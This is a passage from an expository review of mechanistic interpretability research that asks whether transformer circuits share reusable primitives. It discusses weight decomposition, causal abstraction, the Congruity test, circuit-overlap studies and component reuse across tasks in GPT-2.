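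*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) eased both problems by switching to much smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix $UV^\top$ that belongs to one weight matrix. It measures how much of direction $V$ the incoming vector contains and outputs that much of direction $U$. A second network predicts how important each subcomponent is on each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then ablates the unimportant ones by random amounts and penalises any change in the output, so researchers don't have to guess how many are needed.

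Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried this on a two-layer network with one head per layer, trained on an induction task. Each head has one matrix for queries, one for keys and one for values, where the value matrix determines what the head copies. One subcomponent was enough for five of these six matrices, but the later head's value matrix took eleven. Christensen and Smith think this is because the head has to copy any of 128 tokens, and a single direction can't carry that much information. The decomposition therefore recovered the matching as a few whole operations but split the copying, which is one `aggregate` in RASP, into pieces that handle different content.

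### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, with an average of 205 per token.

The main change is adversarial ablation. Random ablation rarely finds the combination that damages the output most, so an optimiser searches for it by adjusting how far to ablate each supposedly unimportant subcomponent. The decomposition is then trained to withstand these ablations.

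The test has to be this strict because a weaker one would accept a decomposition that is just a lookup table. Someone could invent a separate part for each training text, choose its weights so that it gives the right output there, and declare every other part unimportant on that text. This decomposition would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly on the training texts but explain nothing about how the network works. It fails under adversarial ablation because the optimiser can switch the other parts back on, and they interfere.

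The same requirement discourages feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the simplified stand-ins for MLP blocks used in attribution graphs, the number of features in use grew nearly in proportion to the dictionary. They also found that 57% of the features in a small transcoder had several close matches in one eight times larger, while only 2.7% of subcomponents had several matches in a larger decomposition. This matching comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because separate decompositions don't match each other well anyway.

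The decomposition is far from exact. A model that uses only the important subcomponents predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The decomposition is also only partly robust to adversarial ablation. The worst ablation found with 20 steps of optimisation changes the predictions by 0.83, where 0 means no change, and the worst found with 320 steps changes them by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they don't want complete robustness, because an optimiser could combine tiny, harmless contributions from many unused mechanisms into a large error.

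With the same number of active parts, replacing all four MLP blocks with subcomponents harmed predictions less than replacing them with transcoders. This comparison was somewhat unfair, since transcoders normally train to reproduce each layer's activations, while the subcomponents had trained on the final output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones outperformed the subcomponents, but only under the conditions they had trained in. For example, a transcoder might train on clean inputs and then receive inputs that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Such mismatches made the loss in accuracy 3 to 20 times larger, while the subcomponents did about equally well in every condition. The transcoders seem to have partly learned to compensate for each other's errors. A primitive is supposed to mean the same thing wherever a program calls it,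 so this stability counts in favour of subcomponents.

### Parts that span several heads

The catalogue mostly describes attention in terms of heads. The four-layer model has a head that researchers would ordinarily label a previous-token head, but only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token, and other heads in the same layer also attend to that token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on nearly every token. The two subcomponents match most strongly over short distances, and both have weights in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them.

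The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. That match is stronger further back, and it draws attention to the last boundary in the text. Leaving out an adjustment for distance, a head's score for reading from vector $y$ at position $x$ is a sum over such pairs:

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c \cdot x)\,(U_c \cdot U_{c'})\,(V_{c'} \cdot y),$$

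where $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. Each pair works much like one `select` line, with the difference that several heads can share it. Since attribution graphs leave `select` out, this is the most useful thing that weight decomposition could offer a library learner.

This approach could also correct the circuits themselves. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Six subcomponents alone raise this to 0.895, so by the usual standard they are a very good circuit. But when an optimiser switches some of the other subcomponents back on, the probability falls below 0.0005. A circuit needs 150 subcomponents to hold up reasonably well under the same test, with a probability of 0.443. The small circuit can produce the right answer but leaves out whatever suppresses the wrong ones. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem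 in a large part of the published work on circuits. If they are right, many circuits in the catalogue are too small, and a library built from them would be missing the same parts.

### Editing the parts

If a subcomponent's description is accurate, changing its write direction should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and made it write the direction for "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

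They compared this with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model's weights. With 947 examples, LoRA balanced the intended change against side effects better than the hand edit did. With ten, it did better than the hand edit on the text around emoticons but worse across the whole dataset. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so the edit is a proof of concept on an easy case.

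A second edit comes closer to testing whether the parts behave like functions. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leave the other weights in one large remainder. Their inputs were two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". In the four-layer model, they found 77 subcomponents for the two lines together. When they compared these with separate decompositions of each line, 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 matched only the pandas one, and 32 seemed to serve both.

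Then, in a 12-layer model, they swapped the write directions within each of two pairs of subcomponents that were specific to one line or the other. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on other text hardly changed. They tried no other pairs, so this wasn't the best of many attempts.

The shared code for "import … as" differs from a function because its slot for the name is in the weights. A library function receives its arguments from the program that calls it, so `match previous token` and `match token previous` can use one definition. A subcomponent receives a new activation vector on every input, but its read and write directions stay the same unless someone edits the network. The query subcomponent that works with two different keys is a little closer to a function, though both of those connections are also fixed.

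### Which description should be short

Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of a network's computation, but their method looks for a short description of the weights in use on each input. They acknowledge that these can differ, because a few simple weight matrices can still interact in complicated ways inside attention or an MLP block. They use the description of the weights as a stand-in and have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Gauderis and colleagues doubt that any single measure would be enough, because the complexity of an explanation depends on the goals, prior knowledge and abilities of whoever interprets it.

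One of the substitutes even works against general operations. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed some subcomponents doing two unrelated jobs, so they added a penalty of roughly $s\log_2(1+s)$ for a subcomponent used at $s$ positions. The penalty is about 9,970 for one subcomponent used at 1,000 positions, but about 8,970 in total for two that split those positions equally. They argue that a frequently used part needs more precise numbers because an error in it affects more outputs. In library learning, by contrast, extra uses make a function more worthwhile. The penalty could therefore split one general operation into versions for different contexts, although the ablation requirement limits how far this can go.

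A subcomponent covers only one matrix, so Bushnaq and colleagues also propose a way to group subcomponents into larger mechanisms. The best grouping has the lowest value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group $i$ is in use, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term is the cost of naming the group each time. The second is the cost of describing its contents, and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters.

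Suppose there are about 1,000 groups, so that a name takes 10 bits, and $\alpha$ is 5. Describing two single subcomponents, each in use at 100 positions, takes $200 \times (10 + 5) = 3{,}000$ bits. If they overlap at 60 positions, the merged group is in use at 140 positions and takes $140 \times (10 + 10) = 2{,}800$ bits, so the procedure merges them. If they overlap at only 40, the merged group would take 3,200 bits, so they stay separate. This procedure produced some sensible groups, including one for opening angle brackets that spans two layers, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it and didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully.

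The score merges parts that are used together, whether or not they do similar things. It would never merge two subcomponents that perform the same operation on different kinds of text, although a library learner should find such pairs. The score also checks for overlap only within a single position. In an induction head, the key acts at one token and the query at a later one, so the procedure can miss that the two belong together, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge.

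| | Library learning on circuits | Compressing activations | Compressing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes short | The library and the rewritten circuits | The list of active features | The list of weights in use |
| Data | Circuits that people or software have described | Ordinary inputs | Ordinary inputs |
| Cost of storing the shared parts | Counted | Ignored on large datasets | Ignored on large datasets |
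| Can one part take different arguments? | Yes | No | No |

The third row matters in practice because, if the score doesn't count the storage needed for the parts, it doesn't favor merging two nearly identical operations in different layers. Library learning does count the second copy, so the two methods could be used in sequence.

### Subcomponents as input to library learning

Subcomponents would be a better starting point than attention heads in some ways. They represent attention and MLP blocks with the same kind of unit, they separate functions that a single head combines, and their read and write directions partly describe their inputs and outputs. Finding them also doesn't require writing matched pairs of prompts.

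The subcomponents vary between training runs, which is a serious problem. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model again with different random seeds and compared each subcomponent with its closest counterpart, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions, and only 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored as high as 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally good decompositions. If so, a library might reflect one training run more than the network. Vigouroux and Sharkey found much better agreement on their two lines of Python, so starting with narrow sets of inputs might be wise.

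A circuit of 150 subcomponents for one pronoun is also a long program, and each subcomponent is a pair of directions that mean something only in one part of one network, so Stitch would find no repeated symbols among them. Someone would first have to combine pieces, such as the eleven that copy a token, and express the directions in terms of tokens and positions, as Huang and colleagues do when they translate attention into `select` lines. Researchers have also decomposed only small networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) puts the largest at about $10^8$ parameters, one to three orders of magnitude below the Gemma 2 models for which large sets of autoencoder features are public.

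Heads and transcoder features remain the practical choice for current language models, but a small trial with subcomponents looks feasible. Researchers could train toy networks on induction, duplicate finding and backward copying, decompose each one into subcomponents, and translate those into the small language from the worked example. If the method works, a library learner should find `previous` and `match` without anyone choosing the heads.

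## When two circuits contain the same primitive

Library learning can merge only expressions that the algorithm can match. Stitch matches identical symbols, and babble also matches expressions that its equations make equal. With circuits, researchers mostly decide what counts as the same before library learning begins, when they name the components. A researcher who writes `previous` for heads in two different circuits has already judged that both heads do the same thing, and the library learner cannot check that judgement. Researchers use at least four standards to make it, and these often lead to different conclusions.

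### Four standards of sameness

The easiest standard to check is whether two circuits use the same component, such as an attention head. It applies only within one model, and even there it can mislead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) cites work on the indirect-object circuit in which the same head kept its overall role across sentence templates but carried different internal signals. Different heads in that circuit can also do the same job, as when backup name movers take over after the regular ones are ablated.

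Comparing the wiring allows matches between models, but it would also match induction with the discounting of a repeated name, which do different jobs.

Researchers can also compare only the circuits' input-output functions, but then the result depends on the inputs they try. Suppose every prompt in a study contains a two-word name such as "Mary Smith". At "Smith", a head that reads the previous token and a head that reads the most recent first name both copy "Mary". Someone who saw only these prompts would call both heads `previous`, but on "Mary Jones Smith" the first head copies "Jones" and the second copies "Mary".

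This standard also requires deciding what to compare. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, several heads jointly attend to the previous token. Each head alone may fail to match a previous-token head in another model, even if the group does match.

The last standard, and the hardest to define, is whether two circuits run the same algorithm, meaning they reach the answer by the same steps. A library of circuit operations needs this standard because its programs are supposed to describe what happens inside the network.

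### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines what it means for a network to run an algorithm. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm a group of network variables and a map from the group's activations to the variable's value. Groups can't overlap, and the alignment ignores any network variables left over.

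The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm:

$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i).$$

Here $\tau$ maps activations to the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ maps an intervention $i$ on the network to one on the algorithm. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

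Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment consists of three operations: dropping some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Merging variables is how the definition handles a function spread over several heads. They illustrate all three with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$y_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = x_1 + x_2,$$

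$$\text{output} = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3).$$

For 5 and 3, the three neurons hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues drop $y_3$ and merge $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one variable that indicates only whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The resulting algorithm returns the first number if it is and the second if it isn't.

They present this algorithm as an abstraction of the network, and the two agree on every pair of numbers. But the algorithm seems to fail their own test. If we run the network on 5 and 3 but set $y_1$ and $y_2$ to 0 and 3, their values for 1 and 4, the output becomes $(0 + 3 + 8)/2 = 5.5$. The corresponding change to the algorithm makes it treat the second number as larger, so it returns 3.

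Another algorithm stores the gap between the two numbers, adds it to their sum, and returns half of the total. After the same change it gives $(3 + 8)/2 = 5.5$, and it matches the network after every change of this kind. Both algorithms find the larger number, but only this one follows the same steps as the network.

Geiger and colleagues call this kind of patching an interchange intervention. Real networks have too many possible swaps to try them all, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sampled swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. This makes abstraction a matter of degree. This accuracy also depends on which maps from activations to values researchers allow, since a sufficiently complicated map can make almost any algorithm fit.

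### How many explanations fit one small network

More than one explanation can get a perfect score on these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

They first searched for circuits that gave the right answer on all the validation data when run alone, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

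The number of readings for a whole circuit gets so large because every neuron that can be read in more than one way multiplies it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both of its inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if activations of 1 and above count as "true", and AND if only 2 does.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for each. This time they required an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and they found 159 mappings that reached it, including some for each algorithm. By this standard, the same network runs both algorithms in many places.

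Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. That may be mildly encouraging for research on language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks.

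The explanations probably disagree less than these totals suggest. A circuit didn't have to be minimal, so two of the 85 might differ only in a connection that does nothing. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so there are few ways to tell explanations apart. But they report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation.

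An explanation of a network may not need to be unique if the aim is only to predict or control the network. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

Having many equally valid readings of a circuit is a problem for library learning. Given 45,543 such readings of one circuit and as many of another, a compression search would choose the two that have the most code in common. The resulting library would seem to show that the circuits share functions, when the search had only picked the readings that made them look alike. To guard against this, researchers could run the same search on circuits known to be unrelated and see how much sharing it finds.

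### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks have the same interpretation, without working out what it is. An interpretation is a description of a network's algorithm at a fixed level of detail, and its implementations are all the networks it correctly describes. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations.

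Nobody can list all the implementations, but it is possible to make some. If a component plays no part in a behaviour, altering it gives a slightly different network that still runs the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva use such variants in a procedure called Congruity, which works as follows for networks A and B:

1. Make two variants of A and two of B.
2. Check whether the two variants of A have internal activations at least as similar to each other as one of them has to a variant of B. If so, add one point.
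3. Do the same with A and B exchanged.
4. Repeat $n$ times and add up the points to get $s$.

The similarity measure is how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's, in both directions. The final score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If A and B run the same algorithm, a variant of B should be just as close to A as another variant of A is, so each check succeeds about half the time. With 100 rounds, the two checks might succeed 51 and 48 times, which gives $s = 99$ and a score of 0.99. If the algorithms differ, each network should nearly always be closer to its own variants than to the other's. For example, success counts of 100 and 97 give $s = 197$ and a score of 0.03.

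One weakness of the formula is that it adds the two counts. Suppose A's variants are all very similar and B's vary widely. The first check could then succeed every time and the second never, which would give $s = 100$ and a perfect score of 1. Reporting the two counts separately would show that the second check never succeeded.

#### Six ways to recognise a permutation

To test Congruity on known algorithms, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways. For example, one checks that the gaps between neighbours are equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting.

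They compiled each program into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with between two and six layers and very different widths. Training kept each variant's internal steps consistent with the original program's. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to tell from their answers which algorithm each one ran.

Networks with the same program had high Congruity scores. Scores between different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and scores between a sorting program and a duplicate-finding program averaged 0.01. The 0.43 average is especially relevant to library learning because the sorting programs are different algorithms that share a first step. Stitch would presumably turn that step into a function called `sort`. Congruity can indicate that two networks have something in common, but it doesn't identify what they share.

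The test was somewhat favourable to the method. The variants were trained to follow one program's internal steps, which may have made their activations more alike than those of networks that learn the same algorithm independently.

#### The indirect-object task in two model families

Sun and Toneva then compared ordinary language models on the indirect-object task. Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit, and that models in the Pythia family use a different one that stays consistent across sizes. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with those from a sentence with the names swapped. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

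This result agrees with the earlier findings, and Congruity produced it without a description of either algorithm. The method did require knowing which heads were outside the circuit, but that is easier to find out than what the heads inside it do. Two of the smaller Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high against a GPT-2 model. Sun and Toneva offer only a possible explanation, that the models' name-mover heads might have similar activations.

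Middling scores are hard to interpret. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 labelling parts of speech, the score was 0.48, slightly higher than the average score between two sorting programs.

#### Why the level of detail has to be fixed

Congruity can detect that two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm, because it uses only distances between activations. However, a high score doesn't show at what level of detail the networks agree. Sun and Toneva explain that this depends on how the variants are made. The comparison is fairly detailed if the variants alter only idle heads, but if they alter more, networks with looser similarities will also count as the same.

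Sun and Toneva also prove that sameness becomes trivial if any level of detail is allowed, because two networks that give the same answers can always be described as the same single box that turns inputs into outputs. A third network could run both side by side and average their answers, and each network's algorithm would then be a valid description of it.

Another of their results shows what coarse descriptions do to the evidence. They define the distance between two interpretations by finding, for each implementation of one, the nearest implementation of the other, and taking the largest of these distances in either direction. They prove that

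$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms},$$

where $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two networks' activations and $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation. If a description is so coarse that very different networks fit it, $\kappa$ is large, and similar activations say little about whether the algorithms match.

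Congruity would be most useful for finding near-duplicates in a catalogue of circuits. It compares whole networks on a whole task, so it can't find the shared steps that would go into a library.

### Different circuits for one mechanism

Wiring is the easiest standard to apply with automated methods, because they output a list of connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether differences in these lists reflect differences in mechanism. They used a copying task whose input is five tokens and a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the same five tokens again. The model has to predict the target, the kind of problem that induction heads solve.

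Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models, keeping the task the same and varying how rare the tokens were. They used four bands of token frequency and a mixed condition, and ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, which produced 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands had different connections, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare tokens were bigger. To test whether the models process rare words by a separate mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy on that band by 75.6 percentage points and on the other conditions by 73.3 points on average. The added connections were therefore 97% as useful on the other conditions as on their own band. Across the five models, this ratio ranged from 81% to 97%.

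Repeating the search within one band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits worked equally well on each other's test prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When several routes carry the same information, ACDC can delete any of them as long as another remains, and small differences in the prompts determine which one it keeps.

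To check that the test could detect a difference, they also built a case with two distinct mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of the networks, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLP blocks.

| | Common and rare tokens | Copying and memorised table |
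|---|---|---|
| Overlap of connections, same condition | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of connections, different conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Benefit of specific connections elsewhere | 81–97% | −6% |

The overlap is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either circuit. An overlap of 0.37 between token bands was compatible with one mechanism, while the overlap of 0.21 here occurred with two mechanisms, so overlap alone is a poor guide to whether circuits share a mechanism. Testing whether connections from one condition help in another clearly distinguishes the two cases.

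Some of the evidence for a single mechanism is weaker. In the four larger models, swapping activations between prompts from different bands transferred the intended answer at least 94% of the time. But this was at the layer where swapping worked best, near the end of the network, where the activations may already contain the answer. The result shows that the models store answers in the same form for common and rare tokens, but not that they reach them by the same steps. Stronger evidence is that the previous-token and induction heads were concentrated among the connections common to all conditions.

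Circuits also didn't transfer equally well in both directions. In the largest model, circuits for rarer tokens scored 92.1% on common ones, but circuits for common tokens scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to circuit size. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement again found that circuits with different connections transferred well, but the asymmetry mostly reversed. ACDC's circuits don't specify the token position at which a connection matters, so differences in position could have gone unnoticed.

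Most studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that ACDC had chosen, the accuracy of the common core fell by 22 to 85 percentage points. A published circuit can therefore look complete when much of the computation happens along connections it doesn't list, and a library learner would miss that computation because it would read only the listed connections.

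### Networks with known answers

If researchers know in advance which circuit a network uses, they can test whether their methods find it. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. Each was trained to implement a circuit that Tracr compiled from a program, so the networks are more realistic than those Tracr produces itself. On these networks, ACDC identified the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing did, and about as well as EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients.

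Each network has only one circuit, while a language model has a great many, so *InterpBench* is most useful for ruling methods out.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is broader, with standard tests both for finding circuits and for locating an algorithm's variables inside a network. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB. In their own copying experiments, however, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%. The best method evidently depends on the task and the required circuit size, so a method that scores well on a benchmark may still produce a poor catalogue entry.

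*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses ten of the InterpBench networks to examine the faithfulness score. For each network, EAP-IG produced 25 to 30 different circuits of the same size as the true one. On new prompts, these circuits agreed with the full network on 99.7–100% of answers on average, while the true circuits agreed on 97.3–100%. The true circuit did not beat the EAP-IG average in any of the ten networks, so behaviour alone could not have identified it.

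EAP-IG did not necessarily find 30 different mechanisms. To run the true circuits in the same format, the researchers had to include every outgoing connection of each component, which in one case turned 30 connections into 587. Many of these connections are probably unnecessary, so the different circuits may well have the same essential parts.

Faithfulness scores are also quite often higher for the worse of two equal-sized circuits. When the researchers replaced removed activations with activations from other prompts, this happened in 13–24% of pairs for four behaviours in ordinary language models, depending on the discovery method, and in 2.5–16% of pairs on the InterpBench networks.

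This is probably because a circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and replacing those signals disrupts some circuits more than others. The researchers selected 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of missing inputs was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

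These restored signals may have supplied part of the answer, so the experiment doesn't prove that the circuits were otherwise complete. But it suggests that a primitive may depend on inputs that its description leaves out. Two heads could both perform `match` in the intact network, while only one still works when researchers ablate everything outside its circuit. A faithfulness test would then wrongly suggest that the heads perform different operations.

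Some published circuits are also poor references for comparison. The study includes a four-layer model's circuit for completing Python documentation, but that circuit gave the same answer as the full model on only 34% of new prompts. Matching another circuit to it would provide little evidence about what either model does.

### What a matching rule would have to state

A rule for the catalogue should compare each group of components with a written definition of the primitive, not with other groups. Pairwise comparison can't reliably sort groups into primitives once the rule tolerates small errors. Suppose the rule allows 2% disagreement. Heads A and B disagree on 1.5% of inputs, and B and C disagree on a different 1.5%, so A and C disagree on 3%. Then B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other, and the three heads can't be sorted consistently. A written definition avoids this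 problem because each head either meets it or doesn't, regardless of the other heads.

The definition of `previous` could have two variables, the preceding token and the information that the group of heads adds to the current position. The rule would then specify which interventions to use. A researcher could swap in the heads' output from another text and check that later components respond as if the preceding token had changed. The researcher should use a simple map between activations and tokens, perhaps a linear one, and fit it on text outside the test set.

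The rule also has to specify the range of inputs. A head that meets the definition on short sentences about people should enter the library as `previous` for those sentences only, until someone tests it on code or lists. The inputs should include cases that distinguish the primitive from its closest alternatives, such as "Mary Jones Smith" for the head that might be reading first names rather than the previous word.

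Each reported match should include its error rate, the ablation method and any outside signals the heads depend on. For circuits found automatically, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three separate searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the connections that most of the searches find.

Finally, anyone proposing a rule should show that it can reject a match. The networks that Sun and Toneva trained would be a good test, because they include four algorithms that share a sorting step and two that don't. A rule for `sort` should find that step in all of the first four and in neither of the others.

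## Whether one model reuses the same parts for different tasks

Library learning can shorten a catalogue of circuits only if the circuits share operations. The most direct evidence of this would be one model reusing the same heads or neurons for several tasks. Researchers have found such cases, one of them very convincing. But automated methods also find that circuits for unrelated tasks share many components, so shared components are weak evidence of a shared operation.

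### Names and colours in GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 medium. The first is the indirect-object task, for which the paper reports the same kinds of heads as in GPT-2 small. The second, Colored Objects, describes three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

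They found both circuits by path patching, which replaces a head's output only where it enters chosen later components. This separates the head's direct effect on those components from its effects through other heads.

In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer to the output. The circuits differ in the step between these. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to the repeated name. In Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads carry the object in question to the end of the prompt, which determines which colour the mover heads read. Of the 32 different heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) are in both.

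For comparison, Merullo and colleagues examined two less similar tasks, continuing a date range and naming a country's capital. Between 17% and 25% of the parts in these circuits also appear in the first two circuits. But these circuits include MLP blocks, which the path patching for the first two left out, so the blocks couldn't match anything. If we count only heads and measure how much of the smaller circuit is also in the larger one, the overlap is 89% for names and colours and 33–57% for the other pairs. The main result is still well above the baseline, but the baseline is higher than the published percentages suggest.

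Merullo and colleagues also tested the shared account by intervening on the model. GPT-2 medium always names one of the three colours on the table, but it names the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active during this task, but they spread their attention over all three colours, so they don't help the mover heads select the right one. When the researchers forced these heads, and one negative mover head, to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

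The higher score proves little by itself, because the researchers' intervention supplied information about which colours were wrong. This is especially true of the negative mover head, which directly lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Changing it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5% and is more informative, because the unaltered mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the indirect-object circuit predicts. So the inhibition step works on both names and colours when it gets the right input. But GPT-2 medium doesn't use it successfully on colours without intervention, and a faithful program for Colored Objects shouldn't call it as though it did.

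### Sequences and string edits

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied tasks that are more obviously alike, namely continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. It found that in GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B, these tasks share a sub-circuit that detects members of a sequence and predicts the next one. The sub-circuit also affects the continuation of Spanish number words and months, and answers to some word problems. This would fit a function such as `next` that takes the kind of sequence as an argument.

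Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested whether circuits could be combined. They trained a small transformer to perform ten edits on strings, such as copying, reversing, or swapping the first and last items. For each edit, they learned a mask that keeps as few individual activations as possible while preserving the model's output. On transformers compiled with Tracr, this method recovered the known circuits exactly.

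The overlap between circuits was a poor guide to what they could do. Overlap is calculated as before, but on activations instead of connections.

| Circuit | Task it was run on | Overlap with that task's own circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the string | Copy | 0.27 | 90% |
| Swap first and last | Copy | 0.37 | 65% |
| Swap first and last | Reverse | 0.42 | 27% |
| Reverse | Swap first and last | 0.42 | 1% |
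| Move first item to the end | Swap first and last | 0.38 | 0% |

The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlap with each other more than most pairs of circuits do, yet they do badly on each other's tasks. The repeat circuit overlaps less with the copy circuit but does well on the copy task, which makes sense because repeating a string involves copying it.

All of these overlaps are higher than chance. The reverse and swap circuits each contain about 16% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.09. But most pairs of circuits in the study have overlaps between 0.20 and 0.30, so nearly every pair would count as related if being above chance were enough.

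Mondorf and colleagues then joined circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. The repeat circuit could perform "echo", which copies a string and repeats its last item, only 6% of the time, and the reverse circuit never could. The combined circuit succeeded 78% of the time, but its accuracy at reversing was only 10%, down from 96%. The original model had already learned to echo, so the larger circuit may have restored enough of the network to do it. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit would test this. In any case, joining two sets of activations differs from one program calling another because it doesn't specify which output becomes which input.

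### Ordinary addition for months, weekdays and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that a model reuses an operation across tasks. They tested Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions: months (such as which month comes six months after August), weekdays, 24-hour time, and plain sums such as `6+8=`.

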